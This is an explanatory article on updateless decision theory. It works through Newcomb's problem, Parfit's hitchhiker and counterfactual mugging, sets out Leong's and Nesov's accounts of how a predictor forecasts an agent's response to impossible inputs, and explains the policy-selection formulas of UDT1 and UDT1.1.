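# How updateless decision theory evaluates choices by removing the agent from the situation

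## Why a choice that will not be made is hard to evaluate

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks a policy, a rule that gives a response to everything the agent might observe. The agent judges each policy by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 on Less Wrong, an online forum, hoping to avoid the paradoxes that arise in older theories. Many of those paradoxes involve an agent whose behaviour somebody else can predict.

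UDT treats the agent as a program running inside the world it is trying to affect. The program gives only one output, so it will never take any of the other options it considers, and it is hard to say what would have happened if it had.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually score an option by its expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent chooses that option, then add up the results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing adds 100 to her utility and studying subtracts 10, and that she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.5 if she does not.

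- Studying: 0.9 × (100 − 10) + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 80
- Not studying: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

So she should study. Studying changes the odds of passing, which a lazier student might overlook by arguing that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He holds the result of the exam fixed while he varies the studying.

The calculation depends on what "if she studies" means, and philosophers disagree about that. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

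| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had performed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they value taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so they take one. Causal decision theorists choose the act that would cause the best outcome, and they object that the money is already in place and nothing done now can move it. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

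One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the problem rewards irrational people, which is no reason to become one.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Both camps do badly on a second problem, in which a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert. A driver offers a lift into town, but only to someone who will pay on arrival. The driver is good at predicting what people will do, but has no way to collect if the hitchhiker walks off. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) traces the case to the philosopher Derek Parfit and sets the fare at $1,000, with a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (Leong, 2018) makes the driver infallible and the fare smaller. A hitchhiker who stays in the desert gets −1,000,000, one who reaches town and pays gets −50, and one who reaches town without paying would get 0.

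Once the hitchhiker has arrived in town, paying the driver loses her 50 and causes nothing good, so a causal theorist would refuse. An evidential theorist would refuse too, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. The driver foresees both refusals and leaves both theorists in the desert, so someone who reliably pays ends up 999,950 better off than either. Leong reports a consensus on Less Wrong that the hitchhiker ought to pay, and adds that the problem is "surprisingly hard to define formally" when the driver is a perfect predictor, one whose forecast is never wrong.

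### The agent as a program

The difficulty is easiest to see with an agent whose workings are completely explicit. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a decision Y. The world is a larger program P that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. If S returns Y rather than Z, every call to S on that input returns Y, and the rest of P runs accordingly.

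Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives a very short world program for Newcomb's problem, which he takes from Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the forum. With the names changed a little, it comes to this:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == "both" else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first call to `agent()` represents the predictor working out what the agent will do, and the second represents the agent choosing between the boxes. Both calls run the same code, so they always agree, which makes the predictor perfect. An agent that takes one box makes `world()` return 1,000,000, and an agent that takes both makes it return 1,000. No agent can make the program return the other two values in the table, $0 and $1,001,000.

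`world()` has no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. Nesov calls such a program a constant program. `agent()` is also a constant program, so nobody can change what the two calls to it in `world()` return. If the code of `agent()` replaces those calls, the result is one long calculation with one fixed answer.

This makes it hard for an agent to compare its options. Suppose its code leads it to take one box. To evaluate taking both, it has to consider what `world()` would return if `agent()` returned "both", which `agent()` does not do. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the general point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so a theory of choice has to explain how to construct the hypothetical world in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't do.

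Neither of the older theories has a good way to evaluate an act the agent will not take. The evidential theorist needs the probability of an outcome given the act, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate enough description of the world gives the untaken act a probability of zero, and division by zero is undefined. They add that putting some uncertainty back does not fully solve the problem. An agent might, for example, take the best action only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. The best action would then look bad, because an agent that took it would probably have been damaged.

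A causal theorist can at least always calculate a payoff for an act the agent won't take. They represent the act as a node in a causal diagram, remove the links from its causes, and set its value directly. In the program above, that means overwriting the result of the second call to `agent()` and leaving the first alone. If the agent one-boxes, changing the second result to two-boxing gives $1,001,000, one of the two payoffs that the original program can never return.

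The obvious repair is to change both calls together, because they run the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in functional decision theory. But what a procedure outputs on a given input is a matter of logic, and no possible world has a different output, just as none has a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Supposing that the procedure outputs something else therefore means reasoning from a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They take some comfort from mathematicians, who reason sensibly about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. But those mathematicians do not yet know which of the two it is, so the comparison is less reassuring for an agent that has already worked out its own choice.

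### A hitchhiker who cannot be in town

In Newcomb's problem, both one-boxers and two-boxers can face the boxes, and only the act that the agent does not perform is impossible. Parfit's hitchhiker is harder to evaluate when the driver predicts perfectly, because a hitchhiker who would not pay can never reach town and face the choice.

Take a hitchhiker whose program never pays. To find out whether this is a sensible way to be, it seems natural to ask how well she does by refusing in town. Spelled out, the question contains the following:

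1. The hitchhiker is in town.
2. The driver brings to town only those who will pay there.
3. This hitchhiker will not pay there.
4. So, from 2 and 3, the hitchhiker is not in town.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any claim follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and the proof takes two steps. For example, it can show that refusing earns the hitchhiker a billion. By line 1, either the hitchhiker is in town or refusing earns a billion, since an "or" statement is true whenever either half is. Line 4 rules out the first half, so refusing earns a billion. The same two steps also prove that refusing loses a billion and that it earns exactly 12.

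An agent that compares its options by proving what each would lead to cannot evaluate refusal this way, because it can prove that refusing leads to every possible score. In *A Short Note on UDT* (2018), Leong observes that explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything, makes all such situations equivalent. An agent who never pays but is in town is then logically no different from an impossible agent in a completely different story.

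The question can't be dismissed as meaningless, because the driver decides whether to stop the car by predicting what this person would do in town. For a never-payer that event never happens, yet the story requires the driver to predict it correctly. The problem is not fully stated until someone defines what the driver is predicting.

Leong considers two ways out and is satisfied with neither. One is to pretend that the driver is very slightly fallible. For example, the driver might draw a number from 1 to 10,000, give anyone a lift if the number is 1, and otherwise predict perfectly. A never-payer can then reach town, and even if the number drawn was 120, it makes sense to ask what would have happened had it been 1. A never-payer can expect 0.9999 × (−1,000,000) = −999,900, against −50 for someone who always pays. As the error rate shrinks, the never-payer's figure smoothly approaches −1,000,000.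 The question has no answer only when the error rate is exactly zero, which suggests that the fault lies in how the question is posed rather than in the nature of infallible drivers. However, Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one, and a method that replaces one with the other cannot allow for that difference.

The other solution is for the driver to check only whether the hitchhiker's presence in town would be logically coherent. Leong objects that nobody has explained what a hitchhiker would concretely have to be like to fail that check. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation hardly seems to commit the hitchhiker to anything. Leong proposes asking instead how the agent responds to an input that describes being in town, whether or not the agent could ever be there.

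### How the theory developed

UDT grew out of a Less Wrong argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation and not just one physical act. Dai's 2009 post appeared while that theory was still unpublished. Yudkowsky answered within weeks with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and followed it with a full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in Dai's theory: choosing a whole policy before taking observations into account, and varying the output of the decision algorithm wherever it occurs. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Dai had relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module to work out consequences. In 2010 Slepnev replaced it, for the prisoner's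 dilemma, with an explicit algorithm that searches for proofs, and Nesov's post on constant programs came out that September. *Updateless decision theories* (Yudkowsky 2016) names Dai and Nesov as co-inventors. In comments on Leong's two 2018 posts, Nesov set out the order of steps examined here. He also conceded there that Parfit's hitchhiker, as Leong understood it, has a problem that UDT cannot handle either.

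Nesov's procedure starts by describing the situation with the decision still unknown. It then finds and removes every instance of the agent, meaning every place where the agent's decision procedure, or something equivalent to it, runs. Finally, it puts each candidate decision into the gaps to see what follows.

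## What the agent receives and what is true of the world

Leong proposes asking how the hitchhiker responds to information that describes being in town. This works because a person can receive and act on information even when it is false.

### Inputs and world models

An input is the data an agent receives, such as memories and observations. What the data suggest may be false or even impossible. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the input as a string of bits. A world model describes how things are, and it has to be consistent because no possible world fits a description that contradicts itself.

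What an agent receives usually matches what is true of the world, since most people who seem to see a town are in one. The two differ when the input is false, as in a problem from Dai's post called counterfactual mugging. If a coin lands heads, a predictor named Omega asks an AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the $100 on heads. So if the coin lands tails, Omega has to work out what the AI's program returns on the input "heads". That input is false, but the program still has an output for it.

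"Heads" could at least have been true. For a never-payer facing a perfect driver, "town" could not. Here are two hitchhikers as programs:

```
def never_payer(x):
    return "refuse" if x == "town" else "wait"

def always_payer(x):
    return "pay" if x == "town" else "wait"
```

We can work out that `never_payer("town")` returns "refuse" without assuming anything about a driver or a desert, so the result can't contradict the story about them. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that the never-payer is actually in town and that the driver is a perfect predictor.

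Every program does something on every input. If the programmer never thought about towns, the program may do nothing or crash, both of which Leong counts as responses in *A Short Note on UDT*. Inputs also stay distinct even when they describe impossible situations, which are not distinct from one another. "You are in town" and "you have drawn a square circle" are different strings, so a program can respond differently to each.

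### Leong's model of the hitchhiker

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* contains a formal model built on this distinction. It has five variables:

- *t* is the time: 0 when the hitchhiker meets the driver, and 1 once she is either in town or stuck in the desert.
- *l* is her location.
- *Act* is what she does in town, if she gets there.
- *Pred* is the driver's prediction of what she would do in town.
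- *u* is her utility.

Under the rules of the story, she is in town at *t* = 1 if *Pred* is Pay and in the desert if *Pred* is Don't Pay.

Leong starts with a set *W* of incomplete world models. Each one lists facts about the world but leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions, so some variables have no value yet. The story needs three:

| World model | *t* | *l* | *Act* | *Pred* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
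| w1: meeting the driver | 0 | Desert | Not in town | open | 0 |
| w2: in town | 1 | Town | open | Pay | open |
| w3: left behind | 1 | Desert | Not in town | Don't Pay | −1,000,000 |

In w2, *u* is −50 if she pays and 0 if she refuses. But *Pred* is Pay in w2 and the driver is never wrong, so only someone who pays can be in w2 without a contradiction. Leong calls such a situation conditionally consistent, meaning that some agents are compatible with it and others aren't. The third row is also conditionally consistent, but an agent who always pays is incompatible with it.

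Next comes a set *O* of observation sequences, with at least one for each world model:

- **o1:** the problem statement; time 0, desert.
- **o2:** the problem statement; time 0, desert; time 1, town.
- **o3:** the problem statement; time 0, desert; time 1, desert.

Leong includes the problem statement in what the hitchhiker receives, so that she observes the rules of the story just as she observes the town. He suggests imagining an oracle that lets her learn the rules directly.

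The model must specify how observations lead to actions. The natural design, in which the hitchhiker infers from her observations which world she is in and then chooses an action for that world, fails for a never-payer who receives o2, because she has no consistent world to infer.

Leong therefore puts a numerical label between the observations and the world model. A fact-derivation algorithm *f* takes a sequence of observations and returns the label, and a separate function *m* turns the label into a world model.

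- *f*(o1) = 1, and *m*(1) = w1
- *f*(o2) = 2, and *m*(2) = w2
- *f*(o3) = 3, and *m*(3) = w3

The algorithm *f* is the same for every hitchhiker, whatever she decides. The decision algorithms, which form a set *D*, take the number and return an action. Given the number 2, the always-payer's algorithm returns Pay and the never-payer's returns Don't Pay. Neither algorithm has to examine the world model behind the number, so nobody has to consider what would follow if a never-payer were in w2.

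### What a perfect predictor predicts

Leong defines the driver's forecast using a sequence of observations *o*, a decision algorithm *d*₀ that is compatible with it, and another, *d*₁, that isn't. Because *d*₀ is compatible, *m*(*f*(*o*)) is a consistent world for at least one kind of agent. Leong defines what *d*₁ would do in that world as *d*₁(*f*(*o*)), the action *d*₁ returns when it receives the label.

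For the hitchhiker, *o* is o2, *d*₀ is the always-payer's algorithm and *d*₁ is the never-payer's. Since *f*(o2) = 2 and the never-payer's algorithm returns Don't Pay on 2, the driver predicts Don't Pay and leaves her in the desert. The same formula works for the always-payer, so a perfect driver is one for whom

*Pred* = *d*(*f*(o2))

whatever the hitchhiker's decision algorithm *d* happens to be. In words, the driver forecasts how the hitchhiker responds to the input "you are in town", whether or not she ever gets there.

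Somebody could check the driver's forecast about an always-payer by waiting in town and watching. A forecast about a never-payer can also be right or wrong, even though there is nothing to watch. A driver who predicted that she would pay would be wrong about her program, just as someone can be wrong about what a calculator would display if somebody pressed a key that nobody ever presses.

The definition swaps a question about the town for a question about a number, which can look like a trick. In the comments on *A Short Note on UDT*, Nesov complained that treating observations as a mere index for looking up a decision throws out useful understanding. Leong answered that the index isn't arbitrary, because any compatible agent who received o2 would correctly conclude that she was in town. The definition includes the always-payer because without somebody who can truthfully receive o2, the number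 2 wouldn't stand for the town or anything else.

The definition also suits only problems in which the agent's responses determine whether she can be in the situation. A driver might stop only for hitchhikers with one particular source code, whatever they would do on arrival. A hitchhiker with different code could then never reach town even if she would gladly pay, and her response to "town" would not explain why. Leong accepts that UDT isn't designed for such cases.

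Leong sums up the distinction by saying it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask what she would do given an impossible input. Nesov thought "meaningless" was the wrong word, because if the input represents the situation and we can ask how the agent would respond to the input, we have one way of reasoning about the situation. Leong more or less conceded that the word was wrong.

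Nesov and Leong still disagreed about method. Nesov would keep the impossible town and treat it as "real enough" to find the agent in. In his version, the hitchhiker is in town but remembers that the driver didn't take her there, because the driver expected her not to pay. She can still decide to pay. Leong replaces situations with observations, which Nesov granted is "easier to describe, but more difficult to reason about in unexpected examples".

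Leong replied that Nesov's picture seems to require an agent who can represent a contradictory world without inferring every statement from the contradiction. Paraconsistent logics allow this, but there are probably several ways to apply them here and no obvious reason to prefer one. Many agents also couldn't use any of these logics. Leong's version seems to be a better definition of what the driver predicts, because a driver may meet hitchhikers too simple to have a model of the world, and they still do something when they receive "town".

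### Why not just make the driver slightly fallible?

Leong rejected letting the driver be wrong 1 time in 10,000, because an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one. With a fare of 50, the objection seems unimportant, since paying is far better with either driver.

It's easy to change the numbers so that it matters. Suppose that arriving in town without paying were worth 20 billion instead of 0. Against the slightly fallible driver, a never-payer can expect

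0.0001 × 20,000,000,000 − 0.9999 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,100

which is much better than the −50 she would get by paying. Against the perfect driver a never-payer still gets −1,000,000, so she ought to pay. Anybody who analysed the perfect driver by pretending that he errs once in 10,000 times would give her exactly the wrong advice.

A defender of the repair could answer that 1 in 10,000 was only an illustration. Paying is best again once the error rate falls below about 1 in 20,000, and a small enough error rate makes it best for any fixed set of payoffs. This is a fair answer as far as the payoffs go.

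But the hitchhiker's behaviour may not change smoothly as the driver's error rate shrinks. She could pay every fallible driver, however small the error rate, and refuse to pay a perfect one. This would be odd, but a program could do it, because the problem statement is part of its input and differs between the two kinds of driver. Shrinking the error rate towards zero would then lead to the wrong prediction that she pays the perfect driver. Leong's definition gives the right prediction, because it uses her response to the input in which the driver is perfect.

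The definition also works for imperfect predictors. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes it as a common misconception that problems like Newcomb's require perfect prediction, when partial ability to predict the agent can be enough. If a driver is right 99% of the time, the driver's forecast equals *d*(*f*(o2)) with probability 0.99.

Leong also rejected having the driver check whether it would be coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town, because he couldn't see what a hitchhiker who never pays would be committing to.

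With inputs, we can describe a never-payer's commitment as the fact that her algorithm returns Don't Pay on the label 2. This is an ordinary fact about her algorithm, even if she never receives a 2. This fact also explains why she can't coherently be in town. So a driver could apply the coherence test after all, but he would first have to work out how she responds to "town", which is already the forecast he needs.

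### Two inputs for one world

Leong points out that the definition may have a gap, because several sequences of observations might lead to the same world model. If the town has a north gate and a south gate that w2 leaves out, arriving by either one produces the label 2. The model then can't represent a hitchhiker who would pay at the north gate and refuse at the south gate, because her decision algorithm receives only the 2 and has to return the same action at both.

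Leong's solution is to describe the world in more detail, with a separately labelled model for each gate. The driver's forecast then depends on which gate he plans to use. A decision theorist would normally leave the gates out, since they affect nobody's payoff. Leong warns that such details can still change what a predictor should forecast about an agent who will never arrive.

### An agent who knows that her input is impossible

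A never-payer who knows her own program and believes the problem statement can work out on receiving o2 that something is wrong. Leong holds that the input is impossible only according to the agent's model, which could be mistaken. Perhaps the driver isn't perfect, or perhaps she isn't in town and the driver is working out what she would do if she were.

Leong examined the second possibility more closely in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the main box only if it predicts that an agent who saw the money there would leave the other box alone. An agent who would take both boxes can never see the main box full, which is the same problem as with the never-payer. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) handles it in the same way, by having the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input.

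A later post, *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, examines more carefully how this changes the problem. In the usual statement, the agent is told that she sees a full box. Taken literally, that leaves her nothing to decide, since only one-boxing is consistent with it. For her to have a real choice, we have to read it as meaning that either she sees a full box or the predictor is simulating her seeing one.

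A commenter thought this was obvious and wrote a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong didn't dispute the program, but said that somebody has to justify it as a translation of the original problem, because "you see a full box" and "you or a simulation of you sees a full box" are different claims. The commenter eventually agreed that Leong was justifying what people already did.

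Nesov argued that an agent who always infers that a situation is possible because she is in it will be wrong whenever the situation is impossible, and that this mistake can leave her much worse off. A hitchhiker might think, "I'm in town, so I must be safe, so there's no point in paying." If her program produces this reasoning on the input "town", the driver can foresee it while she is still in the desert.

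A perverse hitchhiker might try to pay exactly when her input is impossible for her. If she would pay on "town", the driver would take her there, so the input would be possible and she would refuse. If she would refuse, the driver would not take her, so the input would be impossible and she would pay. What she "would do" therefore has no consistent answer, but any actual program written to this plan still does something. If it checks whether the input is possible by running itself on that input, it calls itself until the machine runs out of memory. It hands over no money, and a driver who has read the code will not stop.

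### Rules as observations, and the digits of pi

Leong admits that it is slightly unusual to count the problem statement among the agent's observations. Nobody standing by a road can observe that a driver is infallible. But including the problem statement lets the method cover abstract situations, where the rules are simply given, as well as real ones, where an agent obviously works from her inputs.

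The drawback is that a rule received as an observation can be false, like any other observation. A never-payer who receives o2 could stop believing that the driver is perfect, and it may then be unclear whether she is still responding to the original problem. The model avoids this difficulty because *f* returns 2 regardless of what she believes. UDT doesn't need the oracle. Its input contains only what the agent remembers and observes, and Dai's "mathematical intuition" module relates that input to the world.

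Leong proposes the question "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" as a next step. The 1000th digit after the decimal point is 9, so it is not even in any possible world. An agent can still receive the message that it is even, and a predictor who knows her program can work out whether she would then accept a bet on it.

We learn less here than we did about the hitchhiker. A never-payer can't be in town but an always-payer can, so w2 is a consistent world for some agents, and this gives the label 2 its meaning. No agent lives in a world where the 1000th digit of pi is even, so there is no compatible *d*₀ to start the definition from and no world model for *m* to return. We learn how the agent would act if told that the digit is even, but not whether she would win her bet if it were.

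The standard philosophical account of such questions doesn't help with the bet either. Timothy Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that, according to semantic orthodoxy, every "if" statement of this kind is true when its first half is impossible. On that account, "If the digit were even, she would win" and "If the digit were even, she would lose" are both true. Leong acknowledges that moving to inputs avoids the contradiction but gives few hints about how to solve these problems in general.

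### What UDT already had

After publishing the model, Leong reread the description of UDT and added a note that UDT was already using something very similar. Dai had kept the input string separate from the world programs from the beginning. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes this by defining a set of inputs the algorithm might receive, a set of outputs it might produce, and a set of possible histories for each world program. In the later version of UDT, a policy is a function from the input set to the output set, so it gives an output for every input. If "town" is one of the inputs, even a never-payer's policy gives an output for it.

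"Town" belongs among the inputs that the algorithm "might receive", even though a never-payer can't receive it. Somebody has to specify the set of inputs before the algorithm has picked a policy. At that stage the algorithm may still turn out to pay, so nobody can rule "town" out. Nesov similarly told Leong that the inputs for which the choice of response matters are the ones "whose possibility can't be ruled out".

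Leong's version mainly clarifies two points. A policy includes responses to observations the agent could not make without contradiction, and a predictor forecasts responses to inputs rather than behaviour in situations. Both points were already implicit in Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, where the function representing Omega's prediction takes only the AI's program and the string "heads". But a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, so readers of that example can miss that the method also works when the input is impossible.

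Nesov also objected that the always-payer and the never-payer are two different programs, and that a hitchhiker who is deciding whether to pay is only one of them. Comparing the two therefore means comparing agents, whereas Nesov had assumed that the subject was a decision by a particular agent. The model does not resolve this objection. Leong replied that we can't ask what the hitchhiker should do until we have defined what the driver predicts.

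Leong later named this approach in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*. On the external view, an observer outside the problem compares how well different agents do, and several choices can be consistent with the problem. On the embedded view, an agent inside the problem may know her own algorithm so well that only one choice is consistent. An outside observer can easily compare Leong's hitchhikers, but a hitchhiker who has read her own code and wants to know whether to pay still has to make sense of the option her code rules out.

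## Choosing a response to every possible input

In Dai's theory, the agent estimates how every world it cares about would go for each output it could return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the first version, UDT1, the agent chooses a response only to the input it has received. In the second, UDT1.1, it chooses a policy, which assigns a response to every possible input, and then looks up the response to the input it received.

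### The formula for UDT1

Dai set out UDT1 mostly in prose in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and McAllister later put it into symbols. The formula has these parts:

- *X* is the input the agent has received, and *Y* is an output it could return.
- *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are world programs, one for each world the agent cares about.
- *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are execution histories. An execution history is a record of everything a program does when it runs, so *E*₁ is one way that *P*₁ might go. *E* without a number is a list with one history for each world program.
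- *U*(*E*) is the agent's utility if the programs run as *E* describes.
- *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that they do run that way if the agent returns *Y* on input *X*. Dai calls *M* a "mathematical intuition".

The expected utility of returning *Y* is then

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where the sum covers every possible list *E*. The agent returns the *Y* with the highest total.

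Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem is an easy example because there is only one world program. A competent *M* gives probability 1 to the history that ends with 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box, and to the history that ends with 1,000 if the agent takes both, so the agent takes one box.

An agent may be unsure which program represents the real world, and Dai puts that uncertainty into *U*. If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, then

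*U*(*E*) = *p*₁ × *u*₁(*E*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*₂(*E*₂) + …

where *p*₁ is the probability the agent gave to the first world before it received any input, and *u*₁ is the value of what happens there. The agent may also be unsure how a particular program will run. The code settles that completely, but an agent with limited time can't always work it out, so *M* has to supply probabilities.

Dai assumes *M* without constructing it. McAllister's version requires only that *M*'s probabilities are never negative and add up to 1 for each *X* and *Y*. An *M* that assigned probability 1 to the agent becoming a billionaire by returning the word "banana" would meet both conditions. Dai describes reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and treats even the use of expected utility for it as a "temporary placeholder". The Less Wrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* still lists this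 problem as the missing piece of a full formalization.

This gap matters when an agent considers an output it will not return. Dai's formula gives the agent a way to choose once it knows what each output would lead to. But the formula relies entirely on *M* for the original difficulty, which is working out what an untaken output would lead to.

### What "updateless" means

An ordinary Bayesian agent updates on its input before it chooses an action. It sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the input to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add to 1, and picks the best action for the worlds that are left.

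A UDT1 agent skips this step, although it can often ignore the same worlds. According to Dai, it can leave a world program out of the calculation if the program never calls the agent on input *X* and nothing in the program depends on what the agent returns on *X*.

An agent can leave out a world that its choice doesn't affect, because that world adds the same amount to every option. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to rain and sun, and receives the input "rain". In the rainy world, taking an umbrella makes the day worth 40, and going without makes it worth 10. The sunny world is worth 60 regardless of what the agent would have done in the rain.

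| | Updating on "rain" | Counting both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 40 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 |
| Leave it | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 |

The totals differ, but both calculations favour the umbrella.

An updateless agent can also learn from evidence, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Somebody draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn.

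Suppose the agent's input is "one red ball so far". Orders of drawing that start with a white ball neither supply this input nor depend on the response to it, so only the orders that start with red matter. In those orders, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best response is 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would reach by updating. Choosing every response this way gives a total score of about −7.98 in every order, while an agent that always answered 1/2 would score −10.

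An updateless agent can respond differently to different inputs, but it judges each response by its effects in every world, including worlds that the input seems to rule out.

### Counterfactual mugging

An updateless agent and an updating one come apart when a world depends on the agent's response to an input that does not describe that world. Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. Here is Dai's program for it, with the names changed a little:

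```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and omega_predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The AI starts with $100, and `S` is its decision algorithm. Heads and tails are equally likely, and Dai assumes that utility equals the final balance. If Omega predicts perfectly, the results are:

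| Response to "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An AI that updates on "heads" considers only the first column of balances, where paying leaves 0 and refusing leaves 100, so it refuses. A UDT1 agent must also consider the tails world, because Omega's payment there depends on `S("heads")`, so it pays.

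Omega doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whether the AI would pay or refuse.

- Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*q*) = 50 + 5,000*q*
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − *q*)) = 5,100 − 5,000*q*

Paying is better when Omega's accuracy, *q*, is above 0.505. At 90% accuracy, paying is worth 4,550 and refusing is worth 600. If Omega predicts by tossing a coin, paying is worth 2,550 and refusing is worth 2,600, so the AI should keep its money.

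If Omega is better at recognising payers than refusers, the calculation has to compare how likely Omega is to predict "pay" for an AI that pays and for one that refuses, instead of using a single accuracy figure. Paying is better if the first probability is more than one percentage point higher than the second, because the AI risks $100 to gain $10,000. This assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the AI however much it has. An AI for which a zero balance would be a disaster might reasonably refuse.

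*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the post that introduced the problem, rules out committing in advance. Someone who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract that would cost her $1,000 unless she paid Omega the $100, which would make paying the better choice. But the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when it's too late to sign anything. *Updateless Decision Theory* says a UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. Whether an agent that has seen heads ought to honour a commitment it never made is a separate dispute.

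The same structure occurs without Omega. In a game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice receives a card that is either High or Low, and may show it. An observer who knows her habits then states a probability that the card is High, and Alice pays the square of that probability in dollars.

When her card is Low, she does best to show it, which costs her nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, the observer can infer from her silence that her card is High, and she loses $1 each time it is, for an average loss of $0.50. If she never shows a card, the observer always says 1/2 and she always loses $0.25. A UDT agent can keep its card hidden even when the card is Low and showing it would save money.

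### Two copies that must disagree

In 2010, Dai found a problem that UDT1 did not seem to solve. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

People solve this easily by thinking of something like "1 goes with A, 2 goes with B" and hoping that the other copy thinks of the same pairing. Dai wanted to know whether an agent could reach such a solution just by working out the consequences of its own output.

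Take the copy that receives 1. To evaluate A, it needs to know what its returning A on input 1 implies about the output on input 2. Dai considers both answers:

- If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses B. The copies always match, and neither earns anything.
- If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses A. Both options now seem to be worth $10, so the copy might as well choose A. The other copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they earn nothing.

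Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is for the agent to put its input aside and compare whole policies. There are four:

| Response to 1 | Response to 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy looks at its number only after choosing the policy. The copy that sees 1 returns A, the copy that sees 2 returns B, and they collect their money.

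In McAllister's notation, *f* is a policy and *M* now takes a policy in place of an input and an output:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

If *f*\* is the policy with the highest total, the agent returns *f*\*(*X*) when it receives *X*. The total doesn't depend on which input the agent receives, so the agent could calculate *f*\* before receiving anything and wouldn't have to recalculate it as long as it remembers the result.

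UDT1 can fail even without a tie. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The agent does best by answering "$20" whichever way the coin lands.

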